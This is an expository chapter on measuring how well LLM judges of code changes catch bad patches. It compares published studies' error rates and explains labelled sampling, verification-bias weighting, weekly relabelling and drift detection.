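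A curated set can therefore support the claim that a judge misses a certain kind of fault, that a new version catches more faults of that kind than the old one, or that an update has broken something that used to work. If the items closely resemble real ones of the same kind, the detection rate for that kind may also hold on real inputs. The set can't support a claim such as "this judge catches 84% of bad changes" unless its mix of cases matches the mix in real inputs, and checking that takes a labelled sample of real inputs.

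Rankings of judges need the same care, because they can change between benchmarks, as Norman and colleagues found. The first judge detects 95% of easy bad changes and 40% of subtle ones, while another might detect 85% and 60%. On the curated set, where 80% of the bad changes are easy, the first judge detects more overall, 84% against 80%. In use, where 70% are subtle, it detects fewer, 56.5% against 67.5%. The judge that detects more on the curated set is sure to stay ahead when these proportions shift only if it is at least as good at detecting every type of bad change.

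## What judges of code changes have scored

Nearly all published error rates for judges of code come from curated sets, so they mean little unless the reader knows how the items were chosen. Five studies cover material from single functions to whole pull requests. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) had LLMs grade functions written by people and by other LLMs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) used short functions with and without known bugs. Shen and colleagues used their 90 Django patches. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) used an agent's repairs to code at Meta. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used pull requests on which human reviewers had commented.

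| Study and judge | Items | Source of labels | Share bad | Bad items rejected | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo | 1,405 Java functions | Benchmark tests | – | 50% | 28% |
| Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo | 1,281 Python functions | Benchmark tests | – | 65% | 54% |
| Farrag, six models pooled | 1,036 short functions | Strongest public tests | 59% | 99% | 16% |
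| Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | 90 Django patches that pass the ordinary tests | Stricter tests, then a recheck | 61% | 55% | 6% |
| Maddila and colleagues, a Llama model | 244 patches by Meta's repair agent | Engineers | 77% | 39% | 19% |
| Kumar, best of eight models | 100 pull requests with human comments | Reviewers' comments | All | 31% of reviewers' comments matched | Not measured |

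The judges differ in strength, but the choice of items probably matters more. Claude Haiku 5.5 was a judge in two of the studies, both times at high effort. Farrag's six models accepted buggy functions about 30 times in total, so Haiku rejected at least 95% of the 612 buggy functions even if it made all of those mistakes. It rejected only 49% of Shen and colleagues' wrong patches, even though it could run code in that study. Farrag's buggy functions had all failed their tests, while Shen and colleagues kept only wrong patches that had passed the ordinary tests.

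### Functions and their labels

Crupi and colleagues asked eight models whether functions written for problems in the CoderEval benchmark did what their descriptions required. Before relying on the benchmark's tests, the researchers dropped 59 problems whose official solution failed the tests and 27 whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, with a kappa of only 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python. That model dates from 2023, so these scores are a poor guide to current judges.

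In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) reported that judges reject too much correct code. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on correct and buggy versions of the same functions. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the judges rejected 42% of correct functions when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 61% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix.

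Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models and found much lower rates, partly because the models were better and partly because many of the labels were wrong. In one of the three benchmarks, the test code defined its checks but never ran them, so every function that loaded passed. That benchmark's 533 pairs also contained only 91 distinct correct programs, so each mislabelled program counted about six times on average. The table gives the share of supposedly correct functions that the newer models rejected.

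| Labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| After an audit with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After a further search for defects | 3.7% | 5.9% |

(The first row covers Python only and counts repeated programs each time. The other two remove the repeats and add Java versions.)

In the last step, Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. Of the 406 supposedly false rejections that came with a usable fix, 285 were of defective programs. Some of the defects appear only at numeric limits, such as when an integer grows too large. If programs with only these defects count as correct, the figures in the last row become 5.0% and 8.7%.

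The search concentrated on programs that at least one model had rejected, and this kind of one-sided recheck makes judges look too good. About 260 supposedly correct programs did not get the same scrutiny because no model had rejected them. If one in twenty of these has a defect, all six models missed it, and the share of bad programs accepted rises from about 1% to about 3%.

### Three Claude models on 90 Django patches

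Shen and colleagues took their patches from coding agents' public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They chose a two-to-one ratio of failures to passes, with 60 patches that failed Yu and colleagues' stricter tests and 30 that passed. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance only for Opus, and treat the Sonnet and Haiku results as exploratory.

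Zax Shen, the lead author, develops Trust My Bot, software for running coding agents in which an AI reviewer checks every push to a shared repository before it goes through. The paper discloses this interest. Its results do little to promote such a reviewer, since every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
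|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

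All three models caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and missed one that it had caught. Haiku gained 16 and lost one, and Sonnet gained 12 and lost three. In a paired test, the differences for Opus and Haiku were significant, but Sonnet's narrowly missed the threshold. Opus made nearly all of its gain by medium effort. Going from low to medium cost $0.41 for each extra wrong patch caught, and going from medium to high cost $2.30. Haiku at high effort caught 27 wrong patches, two fewer than Opus at medium, for about 8% of the price. The sample is too small to show whether the two are equally good.

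The false rejection rates at low effort are low partly because some reviews hardly checked the patch. At that setting, Opus accepted 12 of the correct patches and 6 of the wrong ones without producing any reasoning. Every review without reasoning ended in a pass.

The totals of 55 wrong and 35 correct patches come from a recheck of all 90 labels after the reviews. LLM agents applied seven written rules, each of the three authors checked 30 patches, and Shen ruled on every proposed change. Eight labels changed from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test checked a detail missing from the bug report, such as a helper function's name. Three changed from correct to wrong because the patches mishandled an input that the official fix handles.

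Rechecking every label was the right procedure, and the changes went in both directions. But the published counts imply that all eleven changes made the label agree with Opus's verdict at high effort. At that setting, Opus accepted 55% of the wrong patches and rejected 17% of the correct ones under the original labels, compared with 45% and 6% under the revised ones. Opus may have been right about all eleven, but these labels need an outside check because the agents that applied the rules were also language models and the verdicts were already known.

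A larger doubt is whether the bug reports require what the failing tests check. Claude Opus 5.5, this time labeling the data, judged that they do not for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. It found a clear requirement for only 6 and was unsure about 14. (The other three have no failing test.) Without the 32, the data no longer support, for any model, the hypothesis that high effort catches more wrong patches than low effort or the hypothesis that medium effort is about as good as high. This seems to be mostly because only 23 wrong patches remain. Opus's improvement from low to high effort is 22 percentage points with or without the 32.

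The error rates depend much more on whether those 32 patches count as correct. If they do, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches (35%) and rejected 17 of 67 correct ones (25%). It would then be better at rejecting wrong patches than in the main results, but much worse at accepting correct ones. No person has checked how Opus classified the patches, so both readings remain possible.

In 111 of the 290 cases where the reviewer accepted a wrong patch, its feedback described the fault that made the patch wrong, according to LLM coders that compared the reviews with the known faults. The reviewer may have treated the fault as minor or outside the scope of the bug report. A clearer rule about which faults should fail a patch might therefore raise the detection rate without a better model.

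Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced every changed line that wasn't already in the report for 38 of 67 issues. But having seen the answers doesn't necessarily improve a judge's score. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the 28 wrong patches for issues whose fix it had fully reproduced, compared with 31% of the 26 wrong patches for the other issues. Both groups are small, and the patches in the first may be harder to judge.

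### From the study's mix to incoming patches

At high effort, Opus accepted 45.5% of wrong patches and 94.3% of correct ones. The table applies these exact rates to four mixes of incoming patches.

| Share of incoming patches that are wrong | Correct with no reviewer | Correct among accepted patches | Wrong among rejected patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (the study's own mix) | 39% | 57% | 94% |
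| 23% | 77% | 88% | 74% |
| 16.7% (the paper's estimate) | 83% | 91% | 66% |
| 5% | 95% | 97.5% | 33% |

With the mix of correct and wrong patches that the paper estimates, the reviewer cuts the share of wrong patches that get through from 17% to 9%, but a third of its rejections are mistakes. In the study's own mix, only 6% of its rejections are mistakes.

The 16.7% comes from a benchmark in which 1,162 of the 6,973 passing Django patches failed the stricter tests, and it uses uncorrected labels. The recheck relabeled 8 of the 60 wrong patches in the study's sample as correct and 3 of the 30 correct ones as wrong. If the same shares applied to all 6,973, about 23% would be wrong, which is why the table includes that figure. The estimate is rough because 3 in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 26%.

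A team's own share of wrong patches could be higher or lower, because agents wrote all of these patches and the bugs are old ones from a single project. The share also depends on what counts as wrong. METR's maintainers rejected a much larger share of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

### Engineers' verdicts at Meta

Meta's judge decides whether engineers should see a repair an agent has written for a failing test. It is a Llama model whose prompt includes ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones. Engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches, 57 as acceptable and 187 as unacceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the unacceptable patches (39%) and 11 of the acceptable ones (19%).

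Maddila and colleagues emphasise that 87% of the judge's rejections were right. (They list this figure under the acceptable class in their results table, but the counts show that it belongs to the unacceptable one.) Random rejections would have been right 77% of the time, because 77% of the patches were unacceptable. A rejection by Meta's judge therefore only doubles the odds that a patch is bad. Of the patches it let through, 29% were acceptable, compared with 23% of all 244. Its kappa, calculated from the same counts, is 0.12.

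The researchers also adjusted the prompt over several rounds, apparently using these same patches, so the judge may do worse on new ones. Google's judge did considerably better, rejecting 69% of invalid patches. But Meta's judge had no rubric based on a known fix, and it also had to predict matters of taste, such as whether engineers would object to an outdated library.

### Reviewers' comments as labels

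Kumar started with about 3,000 merged pull requests from open-source projects, filtered them to 700, and chose the final 350 using a score based on factors such as the amount of discussion and the size of the change. Each had drawn at least two substantive comments from people. The benchmark therefore contains no changes that reviewers accepted without comment, so it can't measure how often a model would object to such a change.

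Eight models reviewed 100 of these pull requests. Given the diff and a short summary, each raised between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. The abstract gives 15% as the lower end, but the lowest figure in the results table is 21%. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer current.

These rates can't be compared directly with the share of bad patches that a judge rejects. A model that finds the one serious bug in a change but misses four remarks about naming scores 20%, even though it would have stopped the change. The prompt also set a target of about four to six issues per pull request, which limits the score on changes with many comments. On the other hand, the benchmark counts only issues that human reviewers found, so it leaves out the bugs they overlooked.

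A second LLM, GPT-5.2, decided whether a model's comment matched a person's. It classed 19% to 42% of comments as fabricated, depending on the model, which is the study's closest measure to a false alarm rate. The kappa of 0.75 reported for GPT-5.2's matching comes from 30 comments. GPT-5.2 agreed with the reference on 25 of them, so its true agreement rate could be anywhere from 66% to 93%.

### Refactorings and review comments

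Judges have scored higher on tasks that don't require deciding whether code works. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026), two models compared Java code before and after refactoring, which is meant to make code cleaner without changing what it does. ChatGPT 5-mini preferred the refactored version in 91.8% of 146 pairs, and LLaMA 4 Scout did so in 82.9%. The study counted each of these preferences as agreement with human reviewers.

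However, the refactored version was the right answer in every pair and always came second, so a judge that always picked the second version would have scored 100%. The researchers also kept only pairs in which both human reviewers agreed that the refactoring was correct, so the set contains no bad refactorings for a judge to catch. The two models' agreement is weak evidence too. The paper reports a kappa of 0.73 between them, but its table of verdicts gives about 0.09, because both models chose the second version most of the time.

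*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate 176,613 code review comments. Two of the researchers rated a random sample of 100. This is the only one of these studies that validated its judge on a random sample of the material it went on to grade. Llama's kappas with the two researchers' agreed ratings were far higher than those of the code judges.

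| What Llama judged about a comment | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether it is civil | 1.00 |
| What type of issue it addresses | 0.88 |
| Relevance, from 1 to 10 | 0.85 |
| Whether it prescribes, describes or asks | 0.82 |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 10 | 0.76 |
| Clarity, from 1 to 10 | 0.64 |

The results differ mainly because the judges were asked different questions. A judge can tell from a comment alone whether it is polite or about documentation, but whether a patch is correct depends on how the program behaves on inputs the judge may overlook. Crupi and colleagues found a similar difference within a single model. GPT-4-turbo agreed moderately well with people about the quality of code summaries but poorly with tests about whether code was correct. A review comment can be civil, clear and relevant while claiming a bug that doesn't exist, and none of these six ratings would reveal the error.

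Some of the kappas should also be read with caution. Llama classed only 1.2% of the comments as uncivil, so the perfect kappa for civility probably depends on one or two comments. Exact agreement on a ten-point scale is usually hard to reach, yet the kappa for relevance is 0.85. When two other LLMs rated a separate set of 1,668 comments, their scores correlated with Llama's at only 0.58 and 0.60 for relevance and about 0.33 for conciseness. That set was more heavily curated, which may have lowered the correlations. It would still help to know whether the two researchers rated their 100 comments without seeing Llama's scores.

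### What developers do with AI review comments

Developers respond to AI review comments every day, which produces far more data than any labelling project. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 1,202 developers answered a question about how they treat AI comments on the pull requests they review. Of these, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid, and only 4% said they mostly ignore them.

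*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews they received from CodeRabbit, an AI review tool. They accepted 36.4%, by changing the code or opening a ticket, and the remaining 7.3% led to discussion.

A developer may reject a comment even when the tool is right about the code. Developers dismissed as invalid 36% of CodeRabbit's concerns about how the code works, and dismissed another 20% because they didn't fit the project's practices. For concerns about how easy the code would be to maintain, the figures were 25% and 32%. Even "invalid" is one developer's opinion, sometimes given in a hurry, as at DoorDash.

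Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of correctness. A developer may follow a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing about it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that a developer may also change the line in question for an unrelated reason, which researchers who infer acceptance from the code could mistake for acceptance.

Meta's figures show that whether engineers accept a patch can be a poor measure of whether it is correct. Between February and April 2025, Meta's repair agent published 1,589 patches that had passed the judge and other checks. Engineers reviewed 1,285 and landed 405. But in a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 said that the test was already fixed or had been unreliable to begin with, so a sound patch could fail to land because it was no longer needed. Engineers also landed some patches they considered only partial improvements.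 Maddila and colleagues take the share of published patches that landed, 25.5%, as a sign that the judge and the other checks catch poor patches. But that share can't show how much the judge contributed without a comparison group of patches that skipped it.

Even if developers accepted every correct comment and rejected every wrong one, their responses would measure only the judge's precision, which is 30% for the code judge in the running example. If another judge rejected only 27 of the same 10,000 changes, 8 of them correctly, developers would accept its comments at the same rate, but it would catch 1.6% of the bad changes instead of 80%.

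## Drawing a labelled sample of real inputs and keeping it current

Developers' responses cover only the changes an AI reviewer objected to. To find out how many bad changes a judge accepts, a team also has to check a random selection of accepted changes. The team needs a *labelled sample*, a set of real inputs drawn with known probabilities, each with a reference label.

### From a complete list to a random draw

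The team draws the sample from a list of every change the judge was given in some period, with its verdicts. The list should include changes on which the judge timed out or gave a malformed reply, because the team had to handle those too. Several whole weeks are better than a few busy days, since the mix of changes may differ between the week before a release and the week after.

The team needs a rule for duplicates, because a bot may open the same update in 300 repositories and a developer may submit one change six times. If the verdict on every copy matters, all the copies are real inputs, and deleting them changes the base rate. A team that does remove duplicates could treat two changes as one when their diffs differ only in spacing. Keeping only the final version of each change is riskier, because it discards the versions that the judge rejected and the developer then fixed, which are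 often the bad ones.

A script then draws from the list at random, with a recorded seed so that others can repeat the draw. Nobody should swap out a change because it is hard to label. If a change won't build, or the labellers can't agree what it should do, it stays in the sample with the label "unclear", because the judge had to grade it too.

The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because it can sway their labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers tagged 200 quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines, five people to a quote. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggested tags and one group saw none. GPT-4's tags had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the majority votes of the people who saw no suggestions, and 0.79 when scored against people who had read them. The suggestions didn't save any time. Engineers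 looking for bugs may be harder to sway than crowdworkers tagging themes, but it's still easy to hide the judge's verdicts from them.

Labellers can still use the model as a second opinion after recording their own judgements. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators saw the model's output only at that point, and it helped them find examples they had overlooked. An expert then reviewed a subset chosen for its disagreements, so the original labels are still safer for scoring the model.

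Before anyone studies the sample, the team should split it at random into items for adjusting the prompt and items for scoring the judge. Related changes, such as several attempts at the same bug, should go on the same side of the split. Once someone uses the judge's mistakes on the scoring items to improve the prompt, the team can no longer use those items for scoring and needs to draw new ones.

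### Sampling accepted and rejected changes at different rates

A plain random sample of 600 from the 10,000 changes in the running example would contain about 30 bad ones. If only 1% of changes were bad, it would contain about 6, and at 0.1% it would probably contain none.

One response is *stratified sampling*, dividing the list into groups and sampling each at its own rate. The judge's verdict is an obvious way to divide the list, because rejected changes are much more likely to be bad. Suppose the team labels 200 of the 1,350 rejected changes and 400 of the 8,650 accepted ones, and finds about as many bad changes as expected.

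| | Rejected by the judge | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the period | 1,350 | 8,650 |
| Changes labelled | 200 | 400 |
| Weight (real changes per label) | 6.75 | 21.6 |
| Bad changes found | 59 | 5 |
| Estimated bad changes in the period | 398 | 108 |

Rejected changes make up a third of this sample but only 13.5% of the real inputs, so each label has to count for the number of real changes it represents. The estimated detection rate is

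$$\hat d=\frac{59\times 6.75}{59\times 6.75+5\times 21.6}=\frac{398}{506}=79\%.$$

Without the weights it would be 59 of 64, or 92%. But leaving them out makes the judge look worse on false rejections, with a rate of 26% instead of 10%. Only precision needs no weights, because all 200 labels behind it come from the same group.

Medical researchers call the error from leaving out the weights *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5 cancers. Among the people with biopsies, the scan seems to detect 91% of cancers. Weighting the results to represent all 500 people lowers the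 estimate to 57%. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) reports that the problem is still frequent in studies of diagnostic tests.

The weights are correct only if cases were chosen at random within each group. Doctors often can't be sure of that, because a patient with worrying symptoms may be more willing to have a biopsy. A software team that draws its own sample can make sure the choice is random.

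Labelling the same number of inputs from every group can give a less accurate estimate than drawing a plain random sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated checks of GPT-5.5's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions, grouped by how confident the model said it was. With 200 labels, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.46 when each group's share was proportional to its size. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did badly because many labels went to confidence levels that the model rarely used. Both allocations gave estimates that were right on average, since Choi and colleagues weighted them.

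Some studies are designed to cover rare and common verdicts equally, not to estimate the rates in use. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spreads its validation sample evenly over nine models and, within each model, over the judge's possible scores. It reports unweighted figures and fairly presents them as the judge's reliability on that sample, rather than its average agreement over everything it graded.

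### A few missed changes decide the result

The 79% depends heavily on the five bad changes found in the sample of 400 acceptances. The judge missed 100 bad changes in total, and a different random sample could easily have included more or fewer than five of them.

| Bad changes found among 400 accepted ones | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 8 | 70% |

About nine draws in ten would find between two and eight bad changes among the acceptances. The 95% interval around the 79% detection rate runs from roughly 61% to 90%, and nearly all of that width comes from the accepted group. Labelling 400 more accepted changes would narrow the interval to about 66% to 87%, while labelling the other 1,150 rejected changes would move either end by less than a percentage point. A draw with no bad changes among the acceptances would still be compatible with about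 65 missed bad changes and a detection rate of 86%.

A plain random sample of 600 would have given an interval of about 63% to 90% for the detection rate. Dividing the list by verdict didn't improve on that, because it moved labels away from the accepted changes, where the uncertainty is. It did narrow the interval for precision, from 21–40% to 24–36%.

To learn more about missed changes from the same number of labels, the team has to divide the *accepted* changes by another sign of risk, such as the size of the change, its location in the code or a second judge's verdict. Suppose a second judge rejects 1,000 of the 8,650 accepted changes, including 70 of the 100 bad ones. If the team labels 140 of those 1,000 and 260 of the rest, the standard error of the estimated number of missed changes falls from 45 to 35. Without the second judge, the team would need about 630 labels to get that precision.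 The gain is limited because the other 7,650 changes still include 30 bad ones, and each bad change found in that group's sample counts as about 29 in the estimate.

Cronin and Vickers show that this problem can be severe even in a large study. They simulated screening 5,000 people and giving the definitive test to a tenth of them, mostly those with high screening results. They then estimated how well the screening test ranked sick people above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The true value was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people who all had the definitive test would be about as precise. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

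The number of missed cases the checks found mattered, not the number of people checked. When Cronin and Vickers gave 60% of people the definitive test but almost none of those with low screening results, the intervals did even worse, at 67%. They also describe a cervical cancer screening study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no missed cases among the people checked, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. A team reporting a detection rate should therefore also report the number of missed bad changes it is based on.

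### Labelling only what the judge rejected

A team that labels no accepted changes can't estimate the judge's detection rate, because it has no labels to weight for that group. In the running example, labelling all 1,350 rejections would reveal 400 bad changes and a precision of 30%. But the 8,650 accepted changes could still be all good or all bad, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 100% down to 4%. Labels from an appeals process for blocked changes have the same limitation, since they also cover only rejections.

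Labels on rejected changes can still help compare two judges. If the team labels everything that either judge rejected and finds that one caught 400 bad changes and the other 300, the first detects a third more, however many both missed. To get each judge's actual detection rate, the team also has to sample the changes that both accepted. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the medical version of this correction for three screening tests whose combined results determine who gets the definitive test. With two judges, the team would sample from four groups (both reject, both accept, only the first rejects, only the second rejects) and weight each group separately.

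### Giving more labels to what the judge predicts poorly

Human labels cost more than judge verdicts, so researchers have looked for ways to use the verdicts to reduce the number of labels needed. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) has the judge rate every item and people rate a random subset, drawn with probabilities that the researcher sets. The method estimates the average human rating, such as the share of changes that people would call bad. The human ratings correct the judge's average, so the estimate remains valid even if the judge is poor. A better judge reduces the number of human ratings needed for the same precision.

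Kim then asks how to divide the human ratings between types of item. Let $R^2$ be the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. If human ratings vary equally within each type, it follows from Kim's formula that the cheapest design samples each type at a rate proportional to

$$\sqrt{1-R^2}.$$

Kim's example has 500 items of each of two types. The judge predicts human ratings with an $R^2$ of 0.8 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. The best design uses 33 human ratings of the first type and 61 of the second, 94 in all. A design with 150 of the first and 45 of the second is equally precise but needs 195 ratings.

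That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the design with 195 ratings puts most of them where they help least. By Kim's formula, sampling both types at the same rate would take about 101 ratings. In a wider comparison, using different rates reduced the number of human ratings needed by up to 12.9% when $R^2$ was 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for the other, but by barely 2% when it was 0.6 and 0.3.

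The method also needs an estimate of $R^2$ from a pilot study, and an estimate from a curated set can be badly wrong. The code judge's squared correlation is 0.49 on the balanced set but 0.20 on real changes. For a precision that would take 100 human ratings without a judge, the minimum with unlimited judge verdicts is 51 human ratings based on the balanced set, but 80 based on real changes. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low $R^2$. The method also treats human ratings as correct, so it does not protect against unreliable labellers.

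### Choosing a subset that resembles the whole

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with people's by having people label only a selected subset of the items. Other LLMs first score every item, which shows how well the judge agrees with them over the whole collection. The method then draws 20 random subsets and gives people the one in which the judge's agreement with the other LLMs is closest to that overall figure.

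Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, mostly of summaries, stories and medical texts, using 5 to 50 labels at a time. Its average error was 18.7% lower than with random choice, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. But it did better than random choice in only 53.8% of individual trials. Its advantage was largest with very few labels, and at 50 labels it did better in about half of the trials.

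The method relies on the assumption that subsets which misrepresent the judge's agreement with other LLMs also misrepresent its agreement with people. This assumption could fail for code, where several models may overlook the same subtle bug. The models would then agree just as often on a subset full of missed bugs as on one with none. Unell and colleagues suspect that a failure of this assumption explains why their method did worse than random choice on some datasets.

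They also report that their method beat stratified sampling, but the stratified version they tested took equal numbers from each level of the judge's scores and used no weights, so the result isn't evidence against weighted sampling. The study also doesn't test detection rates, and with a base rate of 5%, 50 code changes would include only two or three bad ones.

Plain random sampling is safer when the team wants a detection rate with a trustworthy confidence interval, has no pilot data from real inputs, or expects to reuse the labels for other judges and questions. Metric Match is more suitable for a quick look at a judge's scores when experts have time for only 10 or 20 items. Kim's allocation keeps the valid intervals of random sampling but is worth the extra work only if the judge is much better on some types of item than on others.

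### Relabelling every week

A labelled sample describes the period it came from. If the code judge's rejections rise from 13.5% of changes to 15%, the share of bad changes may have gone up from 5% to about 7%, or the false rejection rate may have gone up from 10% to about 11.6%. Telling which happened requires new labels. Target's team faced the same uncertainty when its judge flagged more recommendations in production than on the benchmark.

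*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix collected human labels every week while testing short messages that explain why it recommends a title. LLM judges checked hundreds of thousands of these messages a week. When a message failed, the LLM that wrote it revised it up to three times, and Netflix dropped it if it still failed. Each week the team drew about 300 messages from three groups: those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that Netflix dropped. The sample favoured newer titles, where the judge was most likely to make mistakes. At least three people rated each message, and the majority decided the label.

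The team then scored the judge and every human rater against those labels. An alert went off if the judge fell more than two standard deviations below the average rater:

$$M(\text{judge}) < \operatorname{mean}(M(\text{raters})) - 2\operatorname{sd}(M(\text{raters})).$$

Here $M$ is a measure such as the detection rate, and the standard deviation is across the raters. Kong and colleagues prefer this to a fixed threshold because a week of difficult messages also lowers the raters' scores and spreads them out, so the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard.

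Careless raters make the rule too lenient. Suppose three raters detect 88%, 85% and 82% of bad messages. The standard deviation is 3 points, and the judge must reach 79%. If they detect 95%, 90% and 70%, the average is still 85%, but the judge needs only 59%. A standard deviation based on three people can vary that much from week to week by chance. On the other hand, each rater's vote helps decide the majority label, which raises the raters' scores and makes the test somewhat harder for the judge.

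No alert went off during the five-week test, for established or new titles. This is mildly reassuring about the judge, but it doesn't show whether the rule would catch a real decline. For a gate on code changes, a team would also want a fixed minimum, because a bad change does just as much damage in a week when people find the changes hard to judge. A random sample of 300 code changes would include only about 15 bad ones. If the judge caught 12 of those, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from 55% to 93%, so the team would have to combine several weeks of data to detect anything smaller than a very large drop.

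Kong and colleagues add each week's labels to the data they use to improve the judge. This is sound as long as they score the judge on those labels before tuning and don't use the same labels to score it again afterwards. Reading the messages every week also revealed faults that the scores would not have shown. Some messages met every requirement but were still confusing, and some compared stand-up specials that shared a few tags but came from very different cultures. The team revised its guidelines when such a pattern recurred.

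### Telling a changed judge from changed inputs

A provider can update the model behind a judge without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects this with a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the items and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. If scores on new inputs fall while those on the fixed items hold steady, the method attributes the fall to the product.

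In Li's main experiment, the judge's model changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which graded chatbot answers slightly more generously. When the judge rescored one of 200 fixed items after every five new inputs, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs. With 50 fixed items and one rescored after every 20 new inputs, it detected the change in only 4 runs. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the 200-item setup detected the same change in 50 of 60 runs. Even in the successful runs on chatbot answers, detection typically took about 500 new inputs.

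Frequent checking needs a statistical test designed for it. Li also tried repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level after every rescoring. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition could produce a new false alarm. Li's own method keeps a running total of the evidence and has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm about an unchanged judge. False alarms also accumulate when each week's check uses separate data. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the weekly rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to about 5%.

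A fixed set of labelled items can't show whether an unchanged judge is getting new inputs wrong. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) fed judges a series of 500 turns from shopping conversations and abruptly changed the mix of human ratings after turn 214. The judges and their prompts stayed the same from turn 164 to turn 265. In one set of runs, a prompt tuned on earlier turns had an average error of 0.37 points on a five-point scale before the change and 0.66 after it. The untuned prompt's error, calculated from the published comparisons, fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. The tuned judge was therefore far more accurate than the untuned one before the change and slightly less accurate after it.

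Further tuning on the new turns put it ahead again by the end. These results are medians of three runs. The judge also received a correct human rating immediately after every turn, which no real team could provide. The results still show why a team needs fresh labels as well as fixed items.

| Scores on the fixed items | Error rates on freshly labelled inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | A change in the rejection rate reflects better or worse inputs |
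| Steady | Changed | The new inputs are harder or easier for the same judge |
| Changed | Steady or changed | Somebody changed the model, prompt or settings |

The labels on the fixed items also go out of date. For example, when a project adopts a new rule about error handling, old labels may no longer match what its reviewers want, and somebody has to relabel the items before the comparison is meaningful.

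### Replacing the judge

A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on three datasets in which a judge picks the better of two answers. They compared each model with the next size or release on each dataset, making 18 comparisons in all. After correction for the number of tests, only two differences were significant. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up, and on one dataset the larger model raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. In the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

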